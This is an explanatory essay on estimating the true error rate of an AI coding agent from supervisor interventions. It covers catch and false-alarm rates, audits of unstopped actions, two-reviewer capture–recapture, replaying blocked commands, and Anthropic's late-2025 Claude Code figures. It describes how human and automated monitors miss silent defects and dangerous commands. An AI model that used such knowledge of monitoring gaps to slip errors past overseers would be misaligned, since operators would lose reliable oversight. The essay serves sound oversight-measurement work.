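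A negative answer is a useful warning that the three rates can't all be right. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this can happen when the catch and false-alarm rates come from a setting too different from the one under study.

Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, so their catch rate may not apply to ordinary mistakes. An estimate based on the wrong catch rate can still look reasonable. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the easiest silent defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time. If a supervisor catches six real errors in a week, the agent made about 8 errors at the first rate and about 75 at the second. An operator should therefore plant the kinds of mistakes its agent actually makes, which it has to learn by examining some of the agent's work.

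The false-alarm rate matters most when errors are rare. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, far too few to determine how often the test gives a false positive. An operator with a good agent needs to measure how often its supervisors stop sound actions at least as precisely as how often they stop bad ones. It can do this by planting requests it knows are fine, or by having someone judge each intervention.

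Airport data lack this information. The system Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, many of them for things like bottles over 100 ml.

An operator also can't measure the two rates once and reuse them for every later model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reuse is valid only if the judge is equally accurate on each model. Human supervisors probably aren't, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

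### Auditing the actions that nobody stopped

The correction fails completely if the supervisor never intervenes, because the formula then gives an error rate of zero or less, whatever the catch rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case with AI agents that handle transactions. An AI model checking their work flagged nothing in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in it.

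The operator can avoid this problem by having someone carefully check a random sample of the actions that nobody stopped. The careful supervisor intervened 39 times in 1,000 actions and let 961 through. An auditor who rechecks 200 of those 961 should find about 1 error if the agent has become much better, about 6 if it is somewhat better and about 17 if it hasn't changed.

Suppose she finds 6 errors. That suggests the supervisor missed 29 among the 961. Someone has already reviewed the 39 interventions and found 20 catches, so the agent made about 49 errors and the supervisor caught 41% of them. The operator can now estimate both the agent's error rate and the supervisor's catch rate without planting any errors. The estimate is rough, because finding 6 errors in the sample is compatible with a total of about 11 to 62 missed errors. But it rules out both the reassuring case, with 5 missed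 errors, and the case in which the agent never improved, with 80.

Random audits are poor at finding very rare errors. If an auditor checks 300 actions and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 1%. For an agent that takes a million actions a month, that would be 10,000 missed errors a month.

It helps to check risky actions more often than routine ones. Suppose 61 of the 961 actions deleted data, sent something outside the company or changed someone's permissions. The auditor checks all 61 and finds 4 errors, then checks a random 100 of the other 900 and finds 2. Each routine action in the sample stands for nine, so the estimate is 4 + 18 = 22 missed errors. She has checked only 161 actions, and no risky action was left out by chance.

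The auditor can also miss errors. If she recognises only 60% of them and found 6 among 200 actions, there were probably about 10. She may also object to sound actions, and if she does so 2% of the time, she will report about 4 errors in a sample of 200 that has none. A second opinion on everything she reports would remove most of these false reports. The operator can also plant known errors in her sample to measure how many she catches. It should avoid telling her what the supervisor decided, because she may just agree.

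Privacy can make audits difficult for a company that sells an agent. Anthropic used its own model to classify how people use Claude Code, and says privacy constraints prevent its staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Its later comparison of harm under manual and automated approval covered only flagged sessions, so it wasn't a random audit. Customers can read their own logs, so they may be better placed to audit the agent than its developer.

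### Comparing two reviewers

Comparing what two people find when they check the same work can show how much both have missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks. If few do, the lake must contain many fish.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and another finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so her catch rate appears to be 50%. If she found half of all the errors, there must be 60. In general,

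total errors = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, which leaves 10 that neither of them found.

This calculation assumes that an error one reviewer catches is no easier than average for the other to catch. In practice, some errors are easier than others for everyone. Both reviewers therefore catch the same errors more often than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low.

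Anthropic's test of dangerous commands shows how much this matters, because the true number of commands is known. Of the 1,053 commands, its testers refused 143 and its software blocked 937, including 137 that the testers also refused. The formula estimates a total of 978, which is only 7% too low. But the testers and the software stopped 943 between them, so the estimate implies that 35 commands got past both, when 110 did. If their catches had been unrelated, about 127 commands would have been caught by both. The ten extra commands in the overlap were enough to make the formula miss two-thirds of those that got past both.

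Even so, the method has an advantage over planted faults because it uses real errors from the agent's own work. The estimate is best read as a minimum if the reviewers have similar training or check in similar ways. Two AI reviewers built on the same model might be even more likely to miss the same errors. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one reviewer looks mainly for security problems and the other mainly for wrong calculations. They would find few of the same errors even if together they found nearly everything.

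The supervisor can be one of the two reviewers. The other then has to check everything she saw, including the actions she stopped, without knowing which ones she stopped. Someone must also confirm that the reported errors are real, because two reviewers rarely raise the same false alarm, and false alarms that only one raises would increase the estimate.

### Replaying the takeovers

Replaying takeovers in simulation can help improve the software as well as filter a company's count. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated the seconds after each disengagement and looked for collisions and near misses. Because these simulations start from what the car and the people around it did up to the takeover, they can be much more realistic than invented scenarios. If a replay exposed a weakness, Waymo used it to develop and test changes to the software.

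*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls it critical to understand correctly how other people would have reacted to the car. Waymo also drove its cars on a closed course to check that they braked as hard in reality as in simulation. The company did not believe that either simulation or real driving alone gave enough information to decide whether a car was ready.

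A coding agent's actions can be easier to replay. An operator can copy the files as they were before the supervisor refused a command, run the command on the copy and see what it does. The operator can also let the agent continue, because some errors do no damage if the agent notices and fixes them a step later. Language models may behave differently each time, so the operator should repeat the replay. If the agent destroys data in 6 of 20 replays, the supervisor was right to stop it, even though the agent would probably have done no harm that time. Actions that affect other people are harder to replay, since a copy of the files can't show how a customer would have responded to an email.

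Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and considers this evidence that it is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The 10% alone supports neither half of that claim, because the blocked actions could have been dangerous, harmless or a mixture. Replaying them would show how many would have caused damage.

Replays can't separate a better agent from a looser supervisor because, like any review of interventions, they cover only the actions that somebody stopped.

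### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to measure a new agent's effect on the number of interventions is to change only the agent. An operator can assign each task at random to the old or the new agent, without telling the supervisors which one they are watching. Both agents then have the same supervisors, rules and mix of tasks, so any difference in interventions must come from the agents or from chance.

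An operator could also keep the old agent on a small share of the work after a new one arrives. Suppose supervisors intervened 125 times per 1,000 actions with the old agent in January. In June they intervene 60 times per 1,000 actions with the old agent and 39 with the new one. The old agent hasn't changed, so the drop from 125 to 60 must come from the supervisors, their rules or the tasks. The fair comparison is between the two agents in June, when the new one's rate is 35% lower. The published count would have fallen by 69%, from 125 to 39.

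The comparison still doesn't show how many errors each agent makes. If the new agent's errors are harder to spot, supervisors will stop it less often for the same number of errors. They may also recognise the newer agent from how it writes and check it less carefully.

The opposite experiment keeps the agent's actions the same and changes the supervisor. Anthropic did this when it gave testers and software the same commands, so the gap between 13.6% and 89% can't be due to one having an easier job. An operator could also show its supervisors a fixed set of recorded actions every few months to see whether their catch rate had changed. The operator would need several sets of similar difficulty, because supervisors would remember the answers.

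An accident occasionally provides something close to an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. For more than a year, a technical fault fed the software some incorrect data, often zeros in place of real records, which made some of the scores wrong. The researchers could recalculate the correct scores and see how workers had treated the faulty ones.

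The software labelled a case a mandatory investigation if it predicted a high enough risk that the child would be removed from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop such a case. They dropped 34% of these cases, and 43% of those where the label was wrong. They also corrected errors where the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

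Later events suggest that the workers were right about many of the underestimated cases. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the other families with scores in the same range.

So people can intervene more when a machine is wrong, even if the rules make that harder. But the difference between 34% and 43% is modest, and workers still followed most of the mistaken labels. An operator who saw only the 34% figure would learn little about the software, since workers had other reasons to drop a case, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

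The workers had advantages that an agent's supervisor may lack. They heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The study was also retrospective, and the fault didn't affect families at random. Missing records can lower the score only of a family that has records, and calls about such families may have been more worrying. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest testing whether workers who start after the software arrives do as well, which matters for developers who have only ever worked with an agent.

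### How the measurements move together

An operator that tracks several measurements can compare the way they move with what each explanation predicts:

| What has changed | Interventions | Planted faults caught | Missed errors found in audits | Harm after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent | Fall | Steady | Fall | Falls |
| More complacent supervisors | Fall | Fall gradually | Rise | Rises |
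| New rule to step in less | Fall suddenly | Fall suddenly | Rise | Rises |
| Harder tasks | Usually rise, but may fall if errors are harder to spot | Steady, unless the planted faults get harder too | Rise | Usually rises |

Every explanation in the table can produce a drop in interventions, so the other columns are needed to tell them apart. The clearest sign of a better agent is that audits find fewer missed errors while supervisors catch as many planted faults as before.

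Complacency and a new rule look alike, except that a rule takes effect on a known date and complacency usually grows over weeks. An operator should therefore record every change to its rules alongside the count. If a rule exempts some actions from approval, however, supervisors may catch the same share of planted faults in the prompts they still see, while more errors go unnoticed among the exempted actions. An audit that covered only prompts would miss this increase.

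People may give agents harder work without making the planted faults harder too. Supervisors would then keep catching the planted faults while missing more of the real errors, and the operator might wrongly conclude that supervision was as good as ever. So the audit column matters even when the planted-fault results look fine.

Operators care most about harm after release, such as a failure that affects customers, but it is a poor early warning. Damage can appear months after a supervisor misses an error, and backups or later tests may prevent it. Serious failures are also rare, so their number varies a lot by chance. A team that averages four a quarter will have two or fewer in about 24% of quarters, even if nothing has improved.

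Several things often change at once, so the sizes of the changes matter too. If the careful supervisor's catch rate fell from 80% to 40% and the agent stayed the same, her missed errors would rise from 20 to 60 per 1,000 actions. If her catch rate fell that far but audits show that missed errors rose only to 30, the agent has probably improved as well.

### Anthropic's figures for late 2025

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded from this that its staff were getting better results while needing to step in less often.

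The success rate makes this stronger evidence than the intervention count alone. If the staff had just stopped correcting the same agent, more of their hard tasks should have failed. So complacency alone is an unlikely explanation, and it is reasonable to believe that Claude Code and the people using it, together, became better at difficult work.

But the success rate depends partly on the supervisors. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people who know more about the subject of a task succeed more often, so the staff may have raised the rate by learning to give better instructions. The two figures may also describe different work, since the success rate covers only the hardest of four categories of task, while Anthropic doesn't limit the intervention figure to those tasks. Anthropic also doesn't give the success rate's starting point, so it could have doubled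 from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

Claude decided how difficult each task was and whether it had succeeded. If the staff member and Claude both missed a silent defect, the session would count as a success with few interventions, and growing complacency among staff would look like progress. Claude's judgements can be wrong in a consistent direction. In the same study, Anthropic checked how well Claude could tell whether a person was involved in an agent's action, and found that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

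With invented but plausible numbers, the correction formula shows how much remains open. Assume that a session has 60 actions and that the staff stop 3% of sound ones. In August they catch 80% of bad actions:

| | Interventions per session | Catch rate | Errors per session | Missed errors per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 5.4 | 80% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| December, same supervision | 3.3 | 80% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
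| December, looser supervision | 3.3 | 40% | 4.1 | 2.4 |

If supervision stayed the same, the agent now makes less than half as many errors as before. If supervision became looser, the agent has barely improved and more than twice as many errors get through. Both estimates would change if December's sessions were longer. With 100 actions per session and a catch rate of 80%, the agent would make only about 0.4 errors per session.

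Tests without a supervisor avoid some of these problems. The research organisation METR gives models tasks to do alone and rates each task by how long it takes a person. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person almost five hours. Comparing such results for the models that staff used in August and December would show how far the models had improved, but not how many errors the staff had missed, because real work involves different tasks and people who step in.

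To tell a better agent from a looser supervisor, Anthropic would have to publish the number of actions per session, the mix of tasks and the share of sessions on auto-approve for August and December 2025, as well as its staff's catch and false-alarm rates. Its August 2026 test measured a catch rate, but for paid testers working on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic can no longer plant faults in the 2025 sessions, but if it kept the logs, it could mix random samples from the two months, remove the dates and ask experienced programmers to look for errors that nobody stopped.
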